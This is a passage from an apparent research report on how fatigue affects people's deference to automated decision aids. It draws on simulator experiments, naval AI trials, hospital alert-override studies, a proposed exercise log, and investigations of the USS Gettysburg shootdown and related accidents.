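
Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) used the same simulator to overload people in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*. For an hour, 101 students handled either six or 14 tasks a minute with an aid that was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers expected the busier students to rely more on the aid, but those students tended to rely on it less. The heavier load reduced how often students followed the aid on the tanks and made almost no difference on the diamonds. Conscientious students were especially likely to override the aid when busy, apparently because they wanted to take charge themselves.

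Students were not good at judging when to follow the aid. Averaged over all conditions, they followed its advice on 72.9 percent of the tank images and got 75.7 percent right. They would have scored 80 percent by agreeing every time. If the 72.9 and 75.7 percent figures cover the same images, the equations above imply that students accepted about 43 percent of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 20 percent of the right ones.

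Busy students also left more than twice as many images unopened. For half the students, the system acted on its own recommendation if they did nothing before time ran out. An overloaded student in that group could override the aid on the images they opened while leaving it to decide the rest. Aegis's Auto-Special doctrine also acts unless the crew stops it. Counting only the recommendations people actively accept would miss this kind of deference.

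Time pressure had the opposite effect in a pathology experiment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it. The results may differ because the pathology participants had to hurry the judgement itself, while Lin's students had extra jobs to do at the same time. A CIC operator can face both pressures at once, so neither result alone is enough to predict what a busy operator will do.

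### People who say they are tired

In some studies, researchers ask people how tired they are instead of assigning them to a tiring or restful condition. This makes it hard to tell whether fatigue caused a change in behaviour, because tired people may differ from rested people in other ways.

The U.S. Army experiment with drone operators has this weakness because Wilson and colleagues tried to recruit rested operators on their days off, but none would take part. Among the operators who felt most fatigued, trust in the 90 percent accurate aid was 5.0 points higher than trust in the 70 percent accurate one. Among the least fatigued, the gap was 0.4 points. Wilson and colleagues draw on the drone results above to suggest that tired operators see monitoring an aid as an extra job. But their own fatigue result is about trust ratings and does not show whether tired operators used the aid differently.

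Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested whether people step in when automation misses something. They had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour periods at the end of a session lasting nearly four hours. One version of the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that might collide, and the other moved one to safety without needing the student's approval. Both versions handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six, which students had to find and resolve themselves. Every three minutes, students rated their fatigue, workload, engagement and trust from 1 to 10.

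Students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when they had just reported more fatigue than was usual for them. The odds fell by a factor of 1.4 with each extra point on the scale. For someone who normally caught 70 percent of the missed conflicts, one extra point would mean catching about 62 or 63 percent. Comparing students with themselves rules out stable differences between people as the explanation, but other things could have changed along with fatigue. Heavier traffic, for example, could make students feel more tired and conflicts harder to spot.

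The result does not clearly show deference either, because tired students might have missed just as many conflicts without any automation. After their trust in the automation had risen, students caught more of the conflicts it missed. If they had missed conflicts because they relied on it too much, their trust should have been high before the misses. The 2025 experiment also did not reproduce the links between fatigue, trust and performance that an earlier study by the same group had found.

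The version of the automation also affected response times. Students whose automation resolved conflicts for them took about 12 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed, but they did not report more fatigue.

### How supervising a machine makes people tired

Driving simulators provide better evidence that monitoring itself causes fatigue, because researchers decided who drove and who watched. In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, Saxby, Matthews and colleagues compared two groups of students on tiring drives with a third group that drove normally. One group had to keep correcting the steering in gusts of wind, which causes "active fatigue". The other watched an automated car for a failure signal that never came, which causes "passive fatigue".

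The students who steered against the wind felt overloaded and distressed, while those who watched the automation lost much more of their energy, interest and concentration. In a second experiment, with 168 students, a van pulled out at the end of the drive. Only passive fatigue, the kind caused by watching the automation, made students brake and steer more slowly and made a crash more likely. It did not affect an ordinary measure of how well they controlled the car. An officer could therefore see a sailor do routine work normally and not realise that the sailor would be slow in an emergency.

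Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, tested 59 drivers who were often short of sleep. Wrist sensors showed that they had averaged about six hours a night over the previous two weeks, close to the sleep of sailors on the 6/6 watch schedule aboard USS Jason Dunham. The researchers did not deprive anyone of sleep for the experiment. Each person did two daytime drives of about 48 minutes, one at the controls and one supervising a self-driving car. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for driving and the second for supervising.

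| Measure | First group | Second group | Third group, with music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rolling eye movements, a sign of falling asleep | 5.0 / 14.5 | 0.8 / 6.9 | 0.8 / 5.8 |
| Self-rated sleepiness, from 1 to 9 | 5.4 / 6.9 | 5.5 / 6.6 | 4.7 / 5.9 |
| Lapses on a five-minute PVT afterwards | 1.0 / 2.3 | 0.6 / 1.7 | 0.8 / 0.5 |

Participants were sleepier when supervising the automated car than when driving on the same day, so differences in the previous night's sleep cannot explain the result. Flynn-Evans and colleagues think that driving had masked sleepiness that was already there. If so, monitoring would be especially risky for crews who are short of sleep, but the evidence for this is weaker. NASA's summary reports stronger effects in people who had slept less. In the full results, however, short sleep went with significantly more slow eye movements during supervision in only one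 of the three groups. The drivers never had to take over from the automated car, so the experiment showed that they were less alert but did not test whether they would have failed to act.

Disengagement can begin much sooner than sleepiness. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 people watched a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each major change it made was correct. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After longer waits, people moved their eyes less and looked at each point for longer. They also responded about a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits than after the shortest.

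Longer time on the task had a different effect. People blinked more often and for longer as the session went on, which suggests falling alertness, but they did not become slower. They judged about 90 percent of the changes correctly, with no clear decline after long waits or late in the session. Both effects therefore appeared before accuracy suffered, at least in this small group. Eye-tracking could in principle warn that an operator is losing focus, but the best prediction of whether the next response would be fast or slow was right only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

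If having too little to do is part of the problem, an extra task should sometimes help. Matthews reports that answering text messages slowed people's emergency responses after normal driving but sped them up after automated driving. Talking on the phone or playing a trivia game made people feel more engaged but did not make them react faster, so feeling more alert does not necessarily mean that someone is ready to act.

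### Tired people who switch automation on

A person who can choose when to use automation might use it to rest and return to the task refreshed. Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, tested this in a monotonous 35-minute drive. One group could switch to full automation, and the other had to drive manually throughout. For the last five minutes nobody had automation, and every driver faced an emergency.

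Drivers who were already tired were more likely to switch the automation on, but this is only a correlation because drivers chose for themselves whether to use it. Having the option did not relieve fatigue, and the group with the option was slower to steer in the emergency. Because the researchers had assigned drivers to the two groups, this is fairly good evidence that access to automation caused the delay. In *Individual differences and automation choice in simulated driving* (Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues, 2011), drivers prone to fatigue became more tired and stressed, especially if they used the automation.

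Choosing automation when tired can be reasonable, since a drowsy person at the controls is also dangerous. NASA notes that some pilots use the autopilot as a backup when they are sleepy. But a person who relies on automation this way may become less able to take over if it fails.

Together, the driving experiments suggest a cycle in which automation removes the active work, monitoring makes people drowsy or disengaged, and drowsy people monitor less well. If tired people also choose more automation, they leave themselves even less to do. A CIC crew might enter this cycle by handing identification to Aegis's doctrines late in a night watch. Each step has some support, but none of these experiments followed the same people through the whole cycle or took place on a ship.

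### Compared with a night without sleep

Long sessions and lost sleep had different effects on the three behaviours that make up deference.

| Behaviour | After a night without sleep | During long or monotonous work |
|---|---|---|
| Checking less | The Berlin students opened more readings | Ficarella and colleagues saw less visual scanning after long waits |
| Agreeing with wrong advice | Fewer Berlin students followed the one wrong diagnosis, and Smith and colleagues found no clear change | The students in the Wohleber experiment followed the aid less overall |
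| Failing to take over | Neither of those two experiments tested an unannounced failure to act | Saxby and colleagues found slower emergency responses, and Griffiths and colleagues found more missed conflicts when students felt tired |

Neither column shows tired people accepting more bad advice. The warning signs in the second column concern monitoring and taking over from the automation, which the experiments with sleep-deprived operators barely tested. The evidence on deference may therefore be mixed partly because researchers measured different behaviours.

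Whether tired people ignore an aid or defer to it may also depend on whether the aid can act without them. Students in the drone experiment had to answer every image, so they could save effort by ignoring the aid's advice. People in an automated car can save effort by letting the car continue without watching it. If this explanation is right, a tired sonar operator who must accept or reject every circle may start to disregard the circles, while a tired crew supervising Auto-Special may let it run unchecked. However, the explanation rests on comparing very different experiments. A direct test would give equally tired people the same aid in two forms, one that needs their approval for each action and one that acts unless they stop it.

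### From two hours to the tenth week

In the drone experiment, students began to leave more images unopened after about 45 minutes. This suggests that problems can start well within two hours, which is a realistic length for part of a watch. At 45 minutes, a sailor on a three-hour watch would still have more than two hours to go. Students' accuracy recovered as the end of the session approached, which suggests that motivation also matters. Sailors know when their relief is due, so a similar recovery near the end of a watch is plausible.

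By the end of the tenth week, however, a sailor on the 3/9 schedule has stood about 420 hours of watch and knows the aid far better than a student does after an hour's training. This experience might make checking quicker and more accurate. It might also lead the sailor to check the aid less, rather than ignore it, if the aid is rarely wrong. The better of the two drone aids was wrong about once in every seven or eight images, so students were often reminded not to trust it completely. A sailor's mistake could also kill someone, whereas the students risked nothing by being wrong.

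Short sleep may also make the decline start earlier, as it did in the half-hour reaction test by Belhout and colleagues. That test did not involve a decision aid, but if the same happens when people monitor one, a sailor in the tenth week could start to disengage well before the 45-minute mark.

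## Decision aids observed in naval trials and in other shift work

Navies have tested decision aids on experienced crews since at least the 1990s, but the published accounts include little about how tired those crews were or how often they overrode the aid. The closest records from everyday work come from hospitals, where software logs how clinicians respond to each alert and a wrong response can harm a patient. However, hospital researchers have better data on how busy clinicians are than on how long they have been awake.

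### TADMUS

The U.S. Navy set up its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme (TADMUS) after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and a congressional investigation suggested that stress had played a part. One product was a prototype display for the two people who decide whether to fire, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display and its main test.

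In earlier simulator sessions, experienced officers had confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, forgotten whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat whatever happened next. The designers therefore chose to organise the available data and leave most of the decision-making to the officers. One panel plotted each track's height and distance over time. Another showed which planned responses were due. A third, "basis for assessment", gave the system's own threat assessment with the evidence for and against it and the assumptions needed to accept it. An officer could check the assessment by reading this panel instead of questioning several people.

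Eight expert teams each ran four crowded peacekeeping scenarios in a combat information center (CIC) simulator, two with an early version of the display and two with only their usual screens. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the contacts that five independent experts considered critical, except late in the scenarios. They also took significantly more of the defensive actions that the rules of engagement required against imminent threats. The officers rated the display 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness.

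Morrison and colleagues recorded tactical actions, control inputs and voice communications, and observers noted every minute whether each officer was attending to the display. On average, officers attended to it 66 percent of the time. This is most of the data a study of deference needs, but the published results include no sleep or watch hours and do not show what officers did when the display's threat assessment was wrong, if it ever was. Officers later asked for a way to override the display's priorities and threat assessments, so the version they used apparently had no override to log, though they could still disregard it and act on their own judgement.

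Teams with the display also talked less. They exchanged less sensor data aloud and asked fewer clarifying questions, which the researchers took as a sign of better awareness. That is plausible, because the questions that became rarer were largely about speed, height and electronic emissions, which the display showed. However, CIC crews also check doubtful labels by asking colleagues, so a crew that had stopped questioning the display would talk less too. Only a run in which the display was wrong could show whether the teams were more aware or had stopped checking the display.

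The programme's last experiment came closer to measuring fatigue. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams that had the display and special training with eight that had neither. The researchers would track the tactical action officer's eyes 250 times a second and ask everyone to rate their workload and fatigue after each 30-minute scenario. The eye-tracking could have shown which evidence the officer looked at before acting. The fatigue ratings would have been less useful because they came from a workload questionnaire whose standard form has no question about sleepiness, and because the teams were students ashore.

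### Trials since 2021

In May 2021, HMS Dragon and HMS Lancaster tried two AI programs during Formidable Shield, a three-week NATO missile-defence exercise. Startle monitored the air picture and gave alerts and recommendations. Sycoiea ranked the threats and suggested which weapon to use. The crews worked in their own operations rooms (the Royal Navy's term for combat information centres) and faced a live supersonic missile.

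The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) quotes a leading seaman who identified threats faster than usual and even outwitted the operations room. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* explains what the programs do and who made them. Neither reports how many recommendations the programs made, how many were right, how many the crews rejected, or how long anyone had slept or been on watch. Both came out on 29 May, during the exercise, so they could hardly have included full results. The exercise was a good opportunity to count right and wrong recommendations, since the organisers of a missile exercise know what each target is and when it was launched.

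Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, has also tested teams of several AI aids in simulated naval command. Tate and Cooke, in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, describe sessions in which military advisers acted as operators and researchers qualitatively assessed trust, usability and awareness of the situation. The aids could recommend conflicting actions, so the project developed another program to arbitrate between them. This creates a new problem for verification, because an operator who sees only the arbitrated answer may never learn that the aids disagreed, and disagreement is one of the easiest ways to tell that something needs checking. Tate and Cooke specify that arbitration should be explainable, which would help operators who had time to read the explanation.

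The most specific recent figures come from the U.S. Air Force's DASH series of command-centre experiments. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the third round of 2025, people working without AI took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48 percent of which were viable. AI tools took under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. These figures compare the best tool with typical human performance, and they describe the plans, not what operators did with them. One officer said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that working with them increased her trust. The account doesn't report how often operators caught faulty plans, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was justified.

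Henley (2025) reports that in the second round, machines generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, producing each set in under ten seconds. Nobody could check that many options as thoroughly as a handful of their own. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later round that lasted two weeks, which would be long enough to study accumulating sleep loss if the crews worked round the clock.

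Press reports on RIMPAC 2026 and a large British trial in 2025 focus on the technology rather than on how operators responded to it. RIMPAC, an exercise around Hawaii, involved more than 30,000 personnel and about 40 planned experiments. Breaking Defense's *Multinational RIMPAC exercise played ‘primary laboratory’ for cutting edge tech* (2026) quotes an admiral who wanted "real-world warfighter feedback", but the experiments it describes concern uncrewed vessels, drone detection and 3D printing. Defence Connect's *AI-powered submarine hunter demonstrates the future of allied undersea warfare* presents an AI demonstration at the same exercise as a display of what the technology can do. The British trial collected data systematically, but UK Defence Journal describes only images and radar returns for developing algorithms.

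None of these accounts reports both how much operators slept and how often they overrode an aid. A navy may have logged both in a trial with secret results, but no published example has turned up. Officers are asking about the link between fatigue and deference. Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, describes watchkeepers standing six hours on and six off for weeks, and wonders whether they will trust AI so much that they stop thinking for themselves.

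In a civilian trial, Lloyd's Register, which inspects and classifies ships, assessed an AI lookout on a container ship during an 828-nautical-mile voyage from Italy to Malta by way of Montenegro. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* reports that the trial measured precision, the share of the aid's detections that were real, and recall, the share of real objects that it detected. The public naval accounts leave out these measures, which an assessor can use to tell when the aid was wrong. The next step would be to record what the officer on the bridge did at those moments.

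### Clinicians who dismiss alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Override rates have reached 96 percent in some hospitals, according to *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*. Researchers often blame "alert fatigue", which means ignoring warnings because there are too many of them. It doesn't necessarily involve lost sleep. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* traces the idea to aviation and nuclear power, where operators faced many false alarms.

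*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. One was overload, from too much work or too many alerts to sort through. The other was desensitisation, in which people stop responding to an alert as it becomes familiar.

Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10 percent with each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. If every extra reminder has the same effect, three of them cut the likelihood of acceptance to about a third of its original level. The amount of work had no clear effect, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

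This last result is mildly reassuring about long deployments, because months of exposure alone did not seem to make clinicians tune out an alert. The effect of extra reminders is harder to interpret, because patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, and a clinician may sensibly deal with the urgent problem and leave the rest for another visit. Ancker and colleagues measured workload by patients and visits rather than hours on shift, so their results cannot show whether clinicians override more as a shift wears on.

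A high override rate is ambiguous even when nobody is tired. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists several good reasons for an override, including a duplicate message, a known exception and a justified clinical decision. Suppose a system issues 1,000 alerts and only 100 are useful. The two clinicians below have the same override rate.

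| Clinician | Useless alerts overridden | Useful alerts overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alert correctly | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| Dismisses nine in ten without reading them | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% |

Telling these clinicians apart requires judging each alert and each response separately, as *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* did. Complaints are no better a guide than the override rate. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one staff member said the system's alerts caused no fatigue because they were too poor for anyone to rely on.

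Hospitals and warships also differ in whether accepting an aid's advice or overriding it takes less effort. A doctor has usually made a decision before the alert appears, so overriding it means carrying on as planned, while accepting it means more work. A CIC operator who sees an automatic label can carry on by accepting it. If tired people take the easier course, they will override more in a hospital and less on a warship. A study showing that doctors dismiss more alerts at the end of a night shift would therefore not show that tired sailors override their aids more often.

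### Working records and experiments

The main advantage of workplace records is that they contain many decisions, made by people who know the job and face real consequences. Wrong advice from a good aid is rare, so an experiment may contain very little of it. Each student in the Berlin night-shift experiment saw one wrong diagnosis, for a total of 32 responses, which a hospital can collect in a morning.

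Such records usually lack a known right answer. A sonar contact that nobody investigates remains unidentified, and an operator's acceptance of a cue does not show that the cue was correct. The records also lack random assignment. Sailors on the midnight watch may be more junior than those on the morning watch, and there may be fewer airliners in the sky at 03:00. If sailors on the midnight watch accept more labels, the reason could be tiredness, inexperience or easier contacts.

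An exercise can avoid part of this trade-off. Its planners control many of the contacts and know what they are. The crew is experienced, works at its own consoles and is short of sleep as usual. The stakes are lower than in combat, where a mistake can lead a ship to fire on a friendly aircraft, as USS Gettysburg did.

### A log for an exercise

Ships already record much of the data needed to study deference to automated aids. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) describes a U.S. Navy kit that collects operational data aboard ship for retraining AI models. In Taylor's *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (2026), an admiral says that the Navy can now observe in real time how combat systems perform. New aids are also arriving, and Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports one example. A study of deference also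 needs a record of the operator that can be matched, decision by decision, with the machine's record.

| Entry | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep over the past week, hours awake, hours into the watch | Wrist sensor and watchbill | Separates the kinds of fatigue |
| Operator's own first judgement, for a sample of contacts | A prompt before the aid's answer appears | Separates agreement from deference |
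| Each recommendation and any confidence shown | Aid's own log | Shows what the operator was told |
| Information checked | Panels opened, questions over the headset, eye-tracking if possible | Measures verification |
| Response and time taken | Console log, including cases where nobody acted | Captures passive acceptance |
| Other contacts and messages at that moment | Combat system and radio records | Allows for workload |
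| What the contact really was | Exercise planners, or independent experts if it is disputed | Separates misuse from disuse |

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers a model for the second entry. Participants classified an aircraft, saw a sometimes incorrect recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer. In some scenarios they received no advice, which provided a baseline. At sea, asking for a first judgement every time would slow the watch and might itself reduce deference, because it makes people think before they see the aid's answer. Asking only on a random sample of contacts would limit both problems and show how much asking changes deference.

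The log would have to be large, because misuse can be detected only when a recommendation is wrong. By a standard calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in misuse from 20 to 30 percent requires about 290 wrong recommendations to rested operators and 290 to tired ones. An aid that is right 95 percent of the time would make that many errors in about 11,600 recommendations. Twenty operators who each receive 20 recommendations an hour, for six hours of watch a day, would reach that total in about five days. In practice the exercise would need to run longer, because repeated decisions by the same person are not independent and there would not be equal numbers of rested and tired operators.

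Planners could shorten a trial by planting false contacts, but too many would teach the crew to distrust the aid. They could also present contacts of similar difficulty at different hours, so that the night watch does not get easier ones. Watch sections could be randomly assigned to those hours.

Sleep may be the hardest entry to collect honestly. On USS Jason Dunham, sensors detected naps on watch that nobody had written down. Sailors who expect a captain to read the log may take off the sensor or open every panel for show. Researchers would get better data if they kept the records off the ship and reported only group results to its officers.

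## Accident investigations

Accident investigators can recover details that published accounts of naval trials leave out, such as what a crew's screens showed, who spoke to whom and when the crew fired. After USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024, Navy investigators concluded that its crew had relied too heavily on the ship's systems and that fatigue may have played a part. They did not establish that fatigue caused the overreliance. The clearest link between fatigue and skipped checks comes from a landing accident on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, but that accident did not involve a decision aid.

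### The night of the shootdown

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defence for the Truman's strike group, made up of the carrier and the warships that accompany it. The group entered the Red Sea on 14 December to protect shipping from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and Gettysburg joined it there on 18 December. Three days later the carrier launched its first strike on Houthi positions.

Press accounts give different times for the shootdown. Air Force Times puts both missile launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Zulu time (UTC) on 21 December. The Red Sea is three hours ahead, so the crew fired at about 02:25 local time on 22 December. This explains why Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* gives the date as 21 December and the Navy gives it as the 22nd. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18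 Super Hornet* gives the local time as "shortly before 2 a.m.", which is about half an hour too early to match the Air Force Times account.

The sequence of events in the table comes from *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), with times converted to local time. Shukla took the sequence mainly from the redacted investigation report. His launch times are about a minute earlier than those in *Air Force Times*.

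| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:49 | Fighters take off to defend the group |
| 21:15 | Gettysburg reports losing Link 16, the network that shares positions between ships and aircraft |
| 21:17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 21:21 | A radar plane reports three possible cruise missiles |
| 23:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons, and the radar plane tracks eight more threats |
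| 00:09 | Two ships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 00:51 | The last strike aircraft lands |
| 02:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 02:24 | Gettysburg announces an engagement and fires |
| About 40 seconds later | Gettysburg fires at the second track |

The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes a U.S. official as saying that the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. By 02:00 most aircraft had landed. A few fighters and tankers were still flying, but people on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft was back.

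Two systems should have corrected that belief. IFF equipment displays the coded replies of friendly aircraft, and Link 16 carries each aircraft's own report of its identity and position. Link 16 had been down from about 21:00 until just after midnight, and its performance had been poor for weeks. According to Shukla, the ship's log recorded an average of 11 IFF failures a day in the preceding week. In the last five hours, the crew dealt with five failures by resetting the system, and nobody reported them to the strike group, whose standing orders required working IFF.

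The faults were intermittent. TWZ quotes investigators who said the display showed out-of-date replies and the system failed to match some replies with shared radar tracks. Intermittent faults are easy to misjudge because each reset seems to fix them.

The watch in the CIC changed while the last jets were returning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction and saw the jets as unknown contacts. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, which required the crew to reduce radar coverage, and that the radar plane overhead also had a fault.

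Shukla names three people involved in the decision to fire: the officer in charge of anti-air warfare, the tactical action officer and the captain. They had a minute or two between detecting the tracks and launching the first missile. The leading jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its two crew members watched the missile rise, assumed it was meant for a drone, then saw it turn towards them and ejected.

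Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The second jet's crew saw a missile pass one or two plane lengths behind them and explode in the water. AP reports instead that the ship stopped this missile shortly before impact, which would mean someone aboard recognised the mistake in well under five minutes. The aircrew's account doesn't imply this. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

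Investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his CIC team could not help him regain it. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

### What investigators said about fatigue, reliance and training

The public findings on fatigue are brief and tentative. Investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the combat information center crew's ability to understand what was happening, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Business Insider, whose reporters saw the report before its release, writes that investigators thought crew fatigue may have contributed. None of the press accounts says how much the crew had slept, how long they had been awake or what their watch schedule was.

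Fatigue is plausible at 02:25 after an evening of missile defence. The operators who had just come on watch could have been short of sleep, but they had not been at their consoles for long, so the decline that develops over a long, monotonous session is a poor explanation for their mistakes. The captain may have been more tired than they were, because he had been dealing with the operation since at least the reassignment of the jets and was not relieved at the change of watch.

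Investigators were firmer about over-reliance. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they faulted people throughout the chain of command for trusting the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. Air Force Times quotes a more specific finding that the crew acted on "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

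Most of the criticism concerned training and procedure. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten days of joint training to two. The cruiser took no part in planning the strike, and Shukla writes that its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, without the plan for the defending fighters. Investigators also criticised a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up and persisting when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

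U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to poor joint training, backup and cohesion. It leaves out both fatigue and over-reliance on decision aids.

### A missing reply

The jets appeared as unknown, and the Gettysburg crew came to believe they were missiles. The crew do not seem to have accepted a false "hostile" label from the machine. It is not public whether a person or a preset rule changed the label. Investigators described reliance on the absence of a reply to the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. A crew who think IFF is working will treat a missing reply as evidence that a contact is not a friend.

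How strong that evidence is depends on what else the crew believe. Suppose that every contact is either a friendly jet or a missile, and that missiles never send a friendly reply. Then

odds of a friend after no reply = odds before × chance that a friend's reply fails to appear

The figures below are invented. They assume that a friend's reply goes missing 2 percent of the time when IFF works and 50 percent of the time when it is failing.

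| What the crew believe | Chance of a friend before the missing reply | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All aircraft are back, IFF works | 10% | 0.2% |
| All aircraft are back, IFF is failing | 10% | 5% |
| Some jets are still out, IFF works | 80% | 7% |
| Some jets are still out, IFF is failing | 80% | 67% |

With these numbers, correcting either false belief alone would have left the crew fairly sure that they faced a missile. They needed to know both that jets were still flying and that IFF was failing. A rested crew with the same two false beliefs would have drawn the same conclusion from the missing reply.

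To avoid the error, the crew had to check other evidence, such as the jets' speed and height, or ask the carrier whether it was expecting any aircraft. Investigators wrote that "multiple data points" identified the aircraft as friendly. Fatigue could have made the crew less likely to look for this evidence or take it in, but so could the shortage of time, the helicopter landing and the poor briefing. The crew's mistake most closely resembles an omission error, one of the kinds of error people make with decision aids.

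### The carrier's own accidents

The US Navy carrier Truman collided with the merchant ship Besiktas-M near Port Said, Egypt, at 23:46 on 12 February 2025. Investigators listed fatigue and a "just get it done" atmosphere among the contributing factors. The carrier was doing 19 knots in crowded water, where the Suez Canal Authority recommends seven or eight. The Maritime Executive's *USN Incident Reports on Truman's Deployment Cite Preventable Errors* (2025) says the captain had left the bridge to rest, with orders to call him if any vessel came within 1,000 yards. The bridge team misjudged the other ship's turn and did not call him until it was 500 yards away.

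At 19 knots a ship covers about 640 yards a minute. If the other vessel's movement is ignored, the captain's order would have given him about a minute and a half of warning, and the actual call gave him about 47 seconds. The carrier needed almost a mile and a half to stop, according to AP, so it could not have stopped in time even if he had been called at 1,000 yards. Resting was a sensible response to fatigue, but at that speed it left the captain dependent on a watch team who might also be tired. The published findings concern judgement, speed and communication, and contain no indication that the team deferred to a decision aid.

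The accident of 6 May 2025 is more relevant to checking. A cable that stops landing aircraft failed, and a fighter's crew ejected before the plane went into the sea. A washer was missing from the machinery below deck, and a connecting pin had worked loose over at least 50 landings. The ship's crew missed the problem during maintenance the day before and in checks on the day of the accident. Task & Purpose quotes the investigators' conclusion that "fatigue was contributory to the crew cutting corners on maintenance", including quality assurance. Sailors had become tired after switching from day to night shifts.

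This is field evidence that tired people check less, and it fits the effort-saving argument. An inspection takes work and nearly always finds the equipment in order, so skipping one usually has no visible consequence. The Berlin students, who checked more at night, had a much easier check to make. However, the maintenance crew were not deferring to a machine, because none had told them the arresting gear was sound. Investigators also found that the crew was understaffed and that many sailors barely understood the equipment. Someone who doesn't know what a correctly assembled part looks like may miss a fault even when rested.

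A third jet rolled out of the carrier's hangar in April 2025 as the ship turned sharply to avoid a missile. Investigators mainly blamed a brake failure and poor communication. Press accounts do not list fatigue among the causes, so investigators may not have cited it automatically whenever a busy crew made a mistake.

### Vincennes, Patriot and the 2017 collisions

In 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an airliner after misreading correct data from the ship's Aegis system. Trusting the system less would not have helped, because they would not have fired if they had believed its data.

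The Patriot case of March 2003 is the opposite. Two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery shot one down, killing both crew members. According to Shukla, American investigators found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and that the Tornado's IFF was probably not working. British investigators also criticised the criteria for classifying such missiles, the rules for opening fire, and the battery's lack of communications equipment. There was no known threat from such missiles in the area. A deliberate pause might have given the system time to correct its classification or the battery's crew time to identify the aircraft by other means.

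| Shootdown | What the system showed | What the crew believed | Would more trust in the display have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A civilian aircraft climbing | A military aircraft descending | Yes |
| Patriot, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The same | No |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | An unknown contact without a friendly reply | A cruise missile | No |

Although Patriot and Aegis have similar modes, Kahn and colleagues report that the Army tended to trust Patriot's automation in 2003, while the Navy kept people more closely in control of Aegis. The Gettysburg shootdown suggests that the Navy's approach is not enough on its own. Three people, including the captain, took part in the decision to fire, but they all had the same false picture of the situation and made much the same mistake as the Patriot crew.

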